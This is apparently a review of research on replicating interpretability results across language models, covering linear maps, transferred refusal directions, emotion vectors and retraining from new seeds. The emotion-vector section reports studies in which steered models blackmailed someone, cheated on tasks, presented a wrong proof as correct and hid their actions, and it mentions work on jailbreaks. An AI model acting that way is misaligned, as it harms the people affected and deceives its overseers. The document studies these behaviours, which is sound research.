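No two separately trained models have exactly the same outputs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how far apart their outputs are. It averages the difference between the log probabilities the two models assign, weighted by the first model's probabilities, and is 0 only when the models agree completely. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map from one model's activations comes close to matching the other's.

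The construction places the token vectors around a circle, with each input's activation pointing closest to the vector of its most likely token. A second model shuffles the tokens around the same circle, and each cluster of activations moves with its token. Both models have the same most likely token for every input, but the second most likely token differs because each token has new neighbours. Lengthening the token vectors pushes almost all the probability onto the top token, so the two models' output distributions become nearly the same. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence between them from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of activations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

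Something similar happened in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one training run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models' test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their activations was only 0.55. So equal performance doesn't guarantee similar activations. The example is weaker evidence that models with nearly equal outputs can have different activations, because the KL divergence between these two models' outputs was about 1.1. Each activation also had only two numbers, which forces ten classes into a ring. In other experiments with small networks, wider networks reached more similar activations.

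The follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, identifies a measure of output that does constrain the last layer. It compares the scores themselves, after subtracting each model's average score, and takes the root of the mean squared difference. If this distance, d, is small enough, the activations must be close to linearly related:

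canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(mμ),

where m is the number of dimensions and μ is the variance of the first model's scores along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. Unlike KL divergence, the distance gives unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones.

KL divergence does limit d when every token has probability at least τ, but the bound, d² ≤ (4 log²τ / τ) × KL, is very loose. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.0001 would then allow a squared distance of more than 2,000.

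The difference is clear when one network is trained to copy another. Nielsen and colleagues trained teacher networks to classify images of birds in such a way that a linear probe could also read off attributes such as crest colour. They then trained student networks on the teachers' outputs alone.

| | Bird class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
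| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on score differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The student trained on KL divergence was the best classifier of the three, yet a probe could read attributes from it only slightly better than chance (0.03). Nobody has yet run this comparison on language models. Ordinary language model training minimises a loss closely related to KL divergence, so good predictions alone do not guarantee a shared linear structure. Other studies do find such structure, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else, such as the early phase of training, may produce it.

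### When a map explains too much

A replicator who expects two models to differ by a change of coordinates will want to fit a map between them, or between a model and a proposed algorithm. But the two may match because of what the map computes rather than because they share the same structure.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a test that resembles activation patching. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an internal variable and trains a reversible map that converts the network's activation into a new list of numbers, some of which are reserved for that variable. The researcher then swaps the reserved numbers between two inputs, converts the result back into an activation, and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

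They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network passes this test for almost any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every possible answer is produced by some activation. An unrestricted map can then recover the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and output an activation that gives that answer.

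Maps that researchers can train come close to this. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. The proposed algorithm tracks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Flexible non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, even though these models cannot do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance much more closely.

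That makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them, and linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map will miss a non-linear structure, while a more flexible map may show one that isn't in the model. Testing on new items partly addresses this, because the non-linear map's accuracy was low when the names in the test set did not appear in the training set.

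Even without a flexible map, several explanations may fit one network, as the two sets of heads in Mamba-2 suggested. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in more than one way, for example by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

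The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. They tested two candidate algorithms and found that both matched the network perfectly under intervention, each in several places. Many subsets of the network also computed XOR on their own, and each had several valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts and controls behaviour may be good enough for some purposes.

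### Carrying directions between models

Theory leaves open how similar trained language models are. In their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that models trained on different data and for different objectives converge on a shared representation. The evidence for this depends on how similarity is measured. Nielsen and colleagues note that Huh and colleagues found limited convergence with standard linear measures, and more when they looked at which items were each other's nearest neighbours.

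In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction found in one model still works after a linear map carries it into another. They used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered source-target pairs. For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the source's activations to the target's, using ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

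They applied these maps to three directions. The first separates requests that models tend to decline from ordinary ones, and adding it makes a model decline ordinary requests too. The second ranks the possible answers to a multiple-choice question by how likely they are to be correct, and the third separates positive from negative reviews. They used the last two only to read activations, not to change what the model writes.

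Recovery is the effect of the carried direction as a share of the effect of the target's own:

recovery = (carried effect − baseline) / (own effect − baseline).

If the target's own direction raises the rate of declining from 2% to 82%, and the carried direction raises it to 42%, recovery is 50%. For sentiment, the study reports plain accuracy, which was 89.5% for the targets' own probes. ARC and TruthfulQA are sets of multiple-choice questions.

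| Prompts used to fit the map | Declining | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts like those the direction was built from | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
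| Control: a random source direction, carried by the ordinary-question map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

Recovery is negative when the carried direction ranks answers worse than the target model does without it. With the extra prompts, model size and family made little difference to how well the declining direction carried over. The direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave 101% recovery in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the direction from the larger model gave 96% in the smaller one.

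Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences between rows by coverage. Suppose the source's activations on the fitting prompts vary only along one coordinate. The regression then has no evidence about the others, and its penalty sends them to zero, so a direction along one of them disappears on the way. Their coverage score, c, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a direction survives this shrinkage. If the two models correspond linearly on the prompts involved, the angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies, on average over noise,

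sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For the declining direction, c was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the extra prompts. In the best case, κ = 1, these values limit the angle to about 28 and 6 degrees. Runs with c of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%.

Coverage depends on the exact form of the prompts as well as their subject. The ordinary questions used to fit the map already included 600 from ARC, but they came without answers, and the ARC direction is used on a question followed by a candidate answer.

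It also explains why earlier attempts to map between models failed when the subject changed. Maps fitted on one subject explained 48% of the variance in the target model's activations on that subject, but on the other eight subjects they did worse than predicting the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine subjects explained 47%, about as much as the nine specialised maps, but a map fitted on eight still failed on the ninth.

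Some failures had other causes. Removing the declining direction from a model transferred less completely than adding it, with 82% recovery even with the extra prompts. In Phi-3-mini, those prompts made recovery worse. The study had scaled all activations to the same length before fitting the maps, and Phi-3-mini's own direction, when computed from scaled activations, also failed at removal. The scaling therefore caused this failure, but a replicator who tested only the carried direction could have attributed it to the model.

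The averages also leave out target models whose own direction did not work. On ARC, a target's own direction had to beat the model's ordinary answers by at least five percentage points, and two of the 11 models fell short. Leaving them out makes sense when measuring transfer, because there is no effect to recover, but they count as failures when replicating the claim that models have a usable correctness direction.

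### What the transfer does and does not test

The study's most impressive result, the 102% recovery, may be its weakest evidence of shared mechanisms. The extra prompts include both requests that models decline and ordinary ones. The difference between these two kinds probably accounts for much of the variation in activations, so even without labels, a regression will learn to map this difference in the source model to the same difference in the target. The target's own direction, built from the same 16 prompts of each kind, recovered 97% of the effect, and the main axis of variation in the target's activations recovered 92%. The models may share little more than the ability to tell the two kinds apart. The 54% recovery from ordinary questions is better evidence of a wider correspondence, because that map had no declined requests to learn from.

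Transfer is more surprising for the other two directions. The target's main axis of variation, which can be found without labels, was useless on ARC (−14%) and gave a sentiment probe 22 points less accurate than the target's own. The transferred directions recovered 88% on ARC and matched the target's own sentiment probe. But the study never steered with these directions, so the results are evidence about the models' geometry, not about whether the target uses the directions.

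The number of pairs also makes the results look more certain than they are. Each of the 11 models appears in many of the 110 pairs, so one unusual model affects a lot of them. Armstrong and colleagues computed 95% intervals both by resampling pairs and by resampling models.

| Recovery with the ordinary-question map | Mean | Interval over pairs | Interval over models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | 54% | 47 to 59% | 37 to 70% |
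| ARC | 16% | 2 to 30% | −23 to 46% |
| TruthfulQA | 77% | 73 to 80% | 69 to 85% |

The choice changes the conclusion on ARC, where the interval over pairs excludes zero but the interval over models includes it. Armstrong and colleagues rely on the intervals over models, which are wider. Even these may be too narrow, because models from the same family are not independent either.

The study supports only a limited version of the convergence hypothesis. At middle depth, the tables of distances in different models had a rank correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.00 for shuffled prompts. But a map fitted on one kind of text often failed on another, so Armstrong and colleagues describe convergence as agreement within the regions where a map was fitted. The linear fit was also worse at the last layer, where the identifiability theorems apply, than at middle depth. These models differ in outputs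 and vocabulary, so the result does not contradict the theorems, but it shows how far real models are from meeting their conditions.

Armstrong and colleagues summarise two other studies from 2026 that raise doubts about whether shared structure affects behaviour in the same way in each model. Usama and Chang found that information shared across models can be decoded from each but has little causal influence on their predictions. Syed mapped a direction linked to misaligned behaviour across four model families and found that it changed behaviour about as much as random directions did.

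### What can be compared, and with which controls

| Quantity | How to compare it between models |
|---|---|
| Change in output after an intervention | Directly, using each model's own direction and controls |
| Accuracy of the best linear probe | Directly, because an invertible linear map does not change it |
| Parallel differences, or the order of points around a loop | Directly, within the part of the activation that affects the output |
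| Distances, angles, shares of variance and RSA scores | Directly, but a difference may have no effect on behaviour |
| A particular direction, subspace or coordinate | Only after fitting a map |

Two models with equal outputs need not have the same distances between their representations, so finding that the distances match gives us extra information. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the models may still work in the same way. For example, an invertible linear map can turn a circle in one model into an ellipse in the other while keeping neighbouring points next to each other.

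A fitted map should be linear unless independent evidence supports something more complex, and the prompts used to fit it should cover the kind of input the direction detects. The test should use new items, including names or topics absent from the fitting data. Sending a random source direction through the same map shows how much effect an arbitrary mapped direction would have. Comparing the mapped direction with the target's own, built and prepared in the same way from the same prompts, shows whether the map was needed.

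Armstrong and colleagues ran versions of most of these controls, but did not test an untrained source model. As with the random copies of BERT, an untrained model might still supply a direction that separates two kinds of request. If that direction recovered most of the effect, the transfer would be evidence about the prompts and the target model, but little evidence of what the source model had learned.

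## Measuring again in another model: emotion vectors

Hollowell set out to replicate *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), which makes both a geometry claim and a use claim. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic mapped 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported that adding these directions to the model's activations changes its behaviour. Other researchers soon looked for the same directions in open models, but most measured the geometry without testing whether it affects behaviour.

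### The original study

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 205,200 short stories, 1,200 for each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. Each emotion's vector is the average for its own stories minus the average over all the emotions. They then removed from the vectors the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably reflect things like formatting and word frequency.

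In a principal component analysis of the 171 vectors, the first axis accounts for about 27% of the variance and orders emotions by valence, or how pleasant they are. The second accounts for about 14% and orders them by arousal, from serene to furious. A 1977 study of 300 people had collected ratings for 45 of these emotions. The first axis correlated with the valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

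The steering results drew more attention. In one test, Claude had the opportunity to blackmail someone over an affair. The technology news site The Decoder reports that adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, while adding the "calm" vector made it less common. Adding the "angry" vector at moderate strength also increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage. A replicator who tried only one strength could therefore conclude either that anger increases blackmail or that it doesn't.

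### The same steps in Gemma

Hollowell's replication in Gemma 2 27B followed the same procedure with newly written stories. Hollowell read 300 of them, and 298 clearly showed the intended emotion without naming it. Gemma has 46 layers, so Hollowell followed the two-thirds rule and used layer 31, where each activation contains 4,608 numbers. Removing the directions found in 500 neutral dialogues reduced the variance in the emotion vectors by 18%.

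| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on the first component | about 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance on the second component | about 14% | 13.4% |
| First component and valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.85) |
| Second component and arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.80) |

The intervals are wide because only 45 emotions have ratings. Both of Claude's correlations fall inside them, so these data can't show whether valence is weaker in Gemma. They also can't show that arousal is equally strong in the two models, even though its correlations are close (0.67 and 0.66).

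The variance shares match closely, but they depend on the layer. In Gemma, the first component accounts for about 27% of the variance around layer 31 and 43% at layer 10. Hollowell chose layer 31 by the two-thirds rule, not because it gave a good match, which makes the agreement more convincing.

Hollowell also sorted the 171 vectors into ten families, as the original study had done. Agreement with Claude's families averaged 0.66 over 50 runs of the sorting procedure, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. Pairs of runs on Gemma alone agreed at only 0.69 on average, so the two models' families matched about as closely as the procedure allows.

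*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) reports a pre-registered follow-up that compared three sizes of Gemma 2 before and after assistant training. The valence correlation was between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six models. On average, assistant training raised it by 0.056 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.083. Both changes were well below 0.15, which Hollowell had set in advance as the smallest difference worth counting. Assistant training therefore barely changes the pattern in Gemma.

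The six models are not independent replications, though, because they come from one developer and were given the same stories. The two smaller sizes were also trained partly to imitate a larger model.

### Why arousal did not count as replicated

Valence was stable across sets of emotions and across layers, as Hollowell required, but arousal was stable across neither. When Hollowell recomputed the components from the 45 rated emotions alone, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. Its correlation with that component also changed sign between layers. With one end of the component fixed as the high-arousal end, the correlation was −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and it stayed positive only from layer 27 onwards.

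The likely reason is that the second and third components account for similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6% at layer 31, so a small change in the vectors can mix them or swap their order. At layer 26, the second component alone has an absolute correlation of 0.41 with arousal, while the best combination of the second and third reaches 0.71. Gemma's vectors contain information about arousal, but it doesn't reliably form the second axis.

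Whether that is a failed replication depends on how one reads the original claim. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote that arousal is a mix of the second and third components, depending on the layer. The results in Gemma replicate that looser claim.

The result also depends on the number of emotions. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 27 emotions and found that no single component captured arousal. The best correlation with arousal was 0.54, compared with 0.89 for valence. This seems to contradict the result in Gemma, so Hollowell repeated the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions drawn from the 171. In two out of three sets, arousal moved off the second component, and the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. The same vectors from the same model therefore give a positive result with 171 emotions and usually a null result with 27.

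Hollowell also ruled out two other explanations. Arousal stayed on the second component without the cleaning step (0.62) and with the human ratings Sun and colleagues used (0.64). A short list of emotions is therefore enough to produce their null result. This doesn't prove that the list caused it, because Sun and colleagues also used different models and a different kind of text.

The text alone can make a large difference. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used all 171 emotions and two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote a set of stories, and then each processed both sets. The table gives the highest correlation in any layer.

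| Model | Stories written by | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The results for arousal depended heavily on which model had written the stories and hardly at all on which model read them. The two models would have looked very different if each had read only its own stories. Each set had only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the other studies, so these vectors are probably noisier.

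Even the valence result depends on the layer measured. In Gemma-4-E4B, with stories written by Apertus, the correlation between valence and the first component peaked less than 40% of the way through the network, was close to zero by layer 18 of 42, and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. A replicator who followed the two-thirds rule would probably have reported that this model has no valence axis. Yet the overall pattern of the vectors changed little across those layers, which suggests that the model still represented valence, but no longer along the first component.

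A one-layer difference in where the correlation is measured can also create a trend across model sizes. The point two-thirds of the way through the smallest Gemma 2 base model falls between layers 17 and 18. The arousal correlation is 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. Hollowell measured a rise of 0.168 from the smallest base model to the largest, but nearly all of it disappears if one rounds up to layer 18 instead of down to layer 17.

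### The pattern before any layer runs

A model looks up each token's starting vector in an embedding table before its first layer. Hollowell used the same stories to compute a second set of emotion vectors from these starting vectors alone.

| Measure | Embedding table | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
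| Similarity of the whole pattern to layer 31 | 0.88 | 1 |

The last row compares the tables of cosine similarities between all pairs of emotions. Before any layer has processed the text, the table's similarity to the one at layer 31 is already 0.88, and it averages only 0.89 over the first twelve layers. Most of the resemblance between related emotions therefore comes from the words in the stories and the vectors the model stores for them. The layers strengthen the valence axis and build most of the arousal axis.

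Gemma learned its embedding table in training, so the table's information about words is part of the model and the pattern isn't an artefact of the method. But if the claim is that the later layers compute how emotions relate to one another, the replication's result should be compared with 0.88, not zero.

In the follow-up, Hollowell tried an even simpler baseline that used no language model. Hollowell split the 100 story topics in half and matched each emotion in one half to an emotion in the other, using only the words in the stories. The match was right for about 88% of the emotions, while guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. Leaving out the single-word names of the emotions made no difference.

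So when two models are given the same stories, some of their agreement comes from the stories. The similarity tables for the Gemma 2 models that Hollowell compared agree at more than 0.99, but the text about fear was the same for every model. Giving each model different stories would test how much of the agreement remains, provided that the word-count baseline is also computed from different stories.

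### Twelve small models and one behavioural difference

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared a wider range of models, covering six families with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. It used 21 categories (20 emotions plus "neutral"). Each model read short passages describing someone's emotion, and Jeong took the activation at the last token. In each model, Jeong used the layer where the 21 vectors were furthest apart in angle, rather than a fixed depth.

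The similarity tables of instruction-tuned models from five families had pairwise rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92, averaging 0.83. The two generations of Llama were the most alike. Versions of the same model before and after tuning agreed even more closely, at 0.92 to 0.985. The sixth family, Gemma 3, did not fit this pattern, probably for numerical reasons.

Jeong then compared two models that behave very differently, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. When a simulated user spent five turns insisting that a correct answer was wrong, Qwen gave up the answer in eight of ten scenarios and Llama in two. When the models had to follow a rule, such as answering in exactly three sentences, Llama scored 0.85 for compliance and Qwen 0.61. Yet their emotion geometries correlated at 0.81, close to the average for all pairs of models. Jeong concludes that the difference in behaviour must arise later in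 the network, in the parts that use the shared emotion representation.

The result does count against the explanation that Qwen gives in because it arranges emotions very differently from Llama. It doesn't show that the two models have the same geometry in general. The 21 vectors are measured from their own average, so they span at most 20 dimensions, while an activation has 1,536 in Qwen and 3,072 in Llama. In the layer that Jeong examined, the models may still differ in how they represent confidence in an answer or disapproval from a user, so the difference in behaviour need not arise after that layer.

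Emotions might even play a part in how the models respond to pressure. Jeong measured the vectors on prose passages, not during the arguments with the simulated user. Two models can represent emotions with the same geometry and still have different emotion vectors active when someone tells them they are wrong. A correlation of 0.81 also leaves about a third of the variation in rank order unshared, and RSA gives equal weight to all 210 pairs, most of which have no obvious connection with giving in to pressure.

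Jeong also compared only one pair, chosen because it had the largest behavioural contrast available. The natural test of a difference claim is whether pairs with less similar geometry also behave less alike. Similarities range from 0.74 to 0.92, so such a relationship could exist, but one pair near the middle of that range can't reveal it.

### How the method can create or hide agreement

A second set of results in the same study makes the first harder to interpret. Jeong extracted emotion vectors from Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and compared the vectors within each model. The vectors came either from passages the model read or from text it wrote. The numerical precision was either 16 or 8 bits per number; 8 bits is commonly used to fit a large model into limited memory.

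| What differs between the two extractions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing text, both at 16 bits | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Eight settings used when the model writes, both at 16 bits | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Writing at 16 bits or at 8 bits, same settings | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Reading at 16 bits or writing at 8 bits | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Jeong's text and one of the figures define the second comparison differently. The table follows the figure because the text's definition would make the second and third rows the same comparison.

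The eight settings include the number of prompts, the layer, the token at which Jeong read the activation, and the average subtracted from each vector. Changing all eight together left almost no agreement between two extractions from the same model, though papers often treat these settings as minor details. Different models correlated at 0.74 or more when Jeong used the same procedure on all of them, so in these experiments the method affected the geometry more than the model did. Jeong did not vary the settings one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

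The last row shows how a comparison between published studies could mislead. For Mistral, the vectors from reading at 16 bits and writing at 8 bits agree at 0.41, more than the 0.22 found when only the precision differs. Someone who compared the two published sets of vectors and attributed the gap to precision would underestimate the effect of precision for Mistral and overestimate it for Llama.

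Lower precision does not always cause trouble. When Hollowell compared common 16-bit and 32-bit formats in Gemma 2 27B, matching vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.99998. Using 8 bits or fewer is riskier, but people with limited hardware often do it. *Gemotions*, an informal project that repeats the full original study in Google's Gemma 4 31B, runs the model at 4 bits.

A model can look as if it shares no geometry with any other because it is anisotropic, meaning that its activations all point in nearly the same direction, whatever the text. Jeong measured anisotropy as the average cosine between the activations for 20 unrelated sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." The average cosine was 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Mistral and 0.997 in the base version of Gemma 3 1B, an angle of about 4 degrees.

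That version of Gemma correlated at about 0.2 with all eleven other models, including the instruction-tuned version. Jeong considers the measurement unreliable, though it could mean that the model represents emotions in a way no other model does. The model also became numerically unstable in its deeper layers at 16-bit precision, and Jeong could not tell how much of the anisotropy came from that. Running it at higher precision would be a simple check.

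Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by subtracting a constant from each similarity table and dividing by the table's spread. This can't change a rank correlation, because it leaves the entries in the same order. A real correction would have to change the vectors before the similarities are computed, for example by removing the direction that all the activations share.

### What steering studies have found

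Hollowell's replication tested only the geometry claim. Hollowell never added an emotion vector to Gemma's activations or removed one, and describes all the evidence as observational. In a check against 12 short scenarios, the vectors' raw readings did not identify the right emotion in any of them. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average reading, the right emotion was among the top 15 in all 12. Hollowell does not count this as a result, because the change was made after the first test had failed.

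Other researchers have steered open models with emotion vectors and found that the models express the emotions. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) reports that stronger steering made the text of Qwen and Llama models more emotional. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) takes emotion vectors from images and adds them to models that process both images and text. Adding a vector made the model more likely to name that emotion and less likely on average to name others, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. As controls, the study compared these effects with those of random vectors of equal length and vectors at right angles to the emotion vectors.

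Some measures of success are too easy to satisfy. Jeong's earlier *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in all nine models, but the main table shows how far the activation moved towards the added emotion. Adding a vector guarantees this movement, at least in the layer where it is added. The numbers also can't be compared between models. Steering towards "happy" moved the activation by 16 in one version of Llama and by 7,591 in one version of Gemma 3, and the paper attributes much of that range to anisotropy.

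*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) reports the strictest test of whether a model uses its emotion vectors. The researchers computed vectors for eight emotions from labelled comments. Together, these vectors span seven dimensions. They then asked two small Qwen models whether texts were positive or negative. A classifier trained only on tweets' positions along the eight vectors could tell positive tweets from negative ones about 90% of the time, so information about sentiment was clearly available.

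They then removed those seven dimensions while the model did the task. As a control, they removed random sets of seven dimensions. For each text, they scaled back the removal of the emotion dimensions until both interventions changed the activations by the same amount. Without this scaling, removing random dimensions would change the activations less, which is the main weakness of an ordinary random control.

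| Extra accuracy lost by removing the emotion dimensions | Tweets | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.39 points | 0.66 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.10 points | 0.57 points |

After correction for multiple tests, the effects were statistically significant on tweets but not on film reviews. Khan and colleagues call both analyses exploratory, partly because they had already examined the tweets. The models seem to use these dimensions to some extent, but much less than the 90% accuracy might suggest. They may also hold the same information elsewhere, since classifiers trained on the full activation did better than those trained on the emotion vectors.

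The cleaning step mattered here as well. Steering along the difference between positive and negative emotions had more effect than steering along any of 50 random directions, but only after Khan and colleagues removed the patterns found in neutral text.

Emotions that are far apart in the geometry can also have similar effects on behaviour. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) reports steering an AI system while it attempted hacking challenges. The vectors for "calm" and "desperate" point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.41, yet each raised the score by about two percentage points. The vector for "patient" is close to "calm", with a cosine of 0.86, but raised the score by only 0.4 points. Reproducing the geometry in a new model would therefore not be enough to predict the effects of steering.

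None of these studies repeats the blackmail experiment. They show that emotion vectors can change what open models write, how they label a text, and how well they do a task. That supports a modest use claim, but it doesn't establish whether desperation makes an open model more likely to blackmail or cheat.

### Emotions or situations

Even a successful repeat of the steering experiments might not show that the vectors represent emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that they may instead reflect the model's situation. People who have run out of options often write in desperate terms, so a vector computed from desperate stories could represent a lack of options. Steering with it would then make a model behave as if it had no options left, and "desperate" would be a less accurate label for the cause of that behaviour than for the stories.

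Peiris notes that in the original results, adding the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat more on its tasks, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. Subtracting the "calm" vector also made it cheat more, and its writing became visibly agitated. Peiris reasons that if desperation caused the cheating, stronger desperation should show in the text. This argument is not decisive, because people can act out of desperation while sounding composed. The lack of visible desperation is more of a problem for the definition of functional emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues use, which covers expression as well as behaviour.

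More evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for paranoia, an emotional state, and perfectionism, a personality trait, made the model stop and think before doing something destructive. Peiris suggests that both put it in a context that calls for care. In another case, the "desperate" vector became more active while the model was stuck on a proof that could not be completed, and less active when it settled on a trivial shortcut. The "satisfied" vector then became more active as the model presented a proof that was wrong. Peiris finds the satisfaction hard to explain as an emotion because the model had achieved nothing, but a person who believed a faulty proof was correct would also feel satisfied.

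Peiris objects that the emotional account is hard to refute, since a different emotion can explain each new case. The situational account has the same problem, because almost any emotion can be described as a response to some situation. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in the episodes from Anthropic's report in which the model hid what it was doing, which could partly separate the two accounts. The report analyses these episodes with a different tool, which breaks activations down into many separate features. Features for concealment were active, but the report gives no readings from the emotion vectors. If those were flat, monitoring emotions would miss an important kind of misbehaviour, but desperation could still play a part in cheating.

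The existing replications can't settle the question either, because they reuse the design of the original stories, along with any confusion between emotions and situations. Having Claude write about the same 100 topics for every emotion reduces the problem, but within each topic, Claude still had to invent circumstances that would make someone desperate.

Hollowell's tests on ordinary text show that the vectors are imprecise. For example, a patent for a combustion engine was among the passages that most strongly activated both "desperate" and "surprised". The vectors respond to emotional passages in general, but for about half of the emotions the single strongest response falls on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word like "the". Random directions do this even more often.

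A more informative replication would use stories in which characters' feelings don't match their circumstances, such as a character who stays calm with no options left, or one who panics despite having an easy way out. If the "desperate" vector followed the circumstances rather than the feelings in several models, Peiris's explanation would have much better support.

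## Training again from a different random seed

Moving the emotion vectors to other models left many possible explanations for any disagreement. Training the same recipe again from a new seed removes nearly all of them. A direction that appears in ten runs differing only in seed is a product of the recipe, whereas one that appears in a single run is probably an accident of that run. This test can't show whether other families of models have the direction too, but a finding that fails it isn't general even within its own recipe.

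### What a new seed changes

The main resource for such tests is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which adds nine new runs to the original one at each of five sizes of Pythia. The seed sets both the starting weights and how the software shuffles the training text and cuts it into sequences. *Start Making Sense(s)*, which uses these runs, describes them as trained on an identical sequence of tokens, but according to van der Wal and colleagues the sequences are unique to each run. Differences between two runs may therefore come from the starting weights, the arrangement of the text, or both.

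A seed does not fully determine a run either. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that identically trained models differ in which adversarial prompts affect them. Two new runs from a released model's own seed matched it barely more closely than runs from other seeds did. Small numerical differences between runs on the same hardware seem to be enough to change the result of training. A replicator who wants the original model therefore needs its saved weights.

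Few developers release more than one run, because each costs as much as the first.

| Family | Parameters | Runs | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million, in five sizes | 10 per size | 154 checkpoints per run |
| MultiBERTs | one size of BERT | 25 | final models, and 28 earlier checkpoints for 5 runs |
| GPT-2 retrainings | 124 and 355 million | 10 | 600 checkpoints per run |
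| DataDecide | 1 billion, and smaller | 3 for each of 25 training sets | trained models |
| Llama 2 retrainings | 7 billion | 10 | nothing |

All of these are much smaller than the 27-billion-parameter model in which Hollowell replicated the valence axis. Nobody outside a large company can currently check whether the axis would reappear if a model of that size were retrained from a new seed.

### Equal scores, different answers

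PolyPythias runs of the same size get similar scores on benchmark questions. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among the 50 runs, both with 410 million parameters, whose training loss had spiked. These could still mislead a small replication, because two runs picked at random from the ten at that size would have a 38% chance of including at least one outlier.

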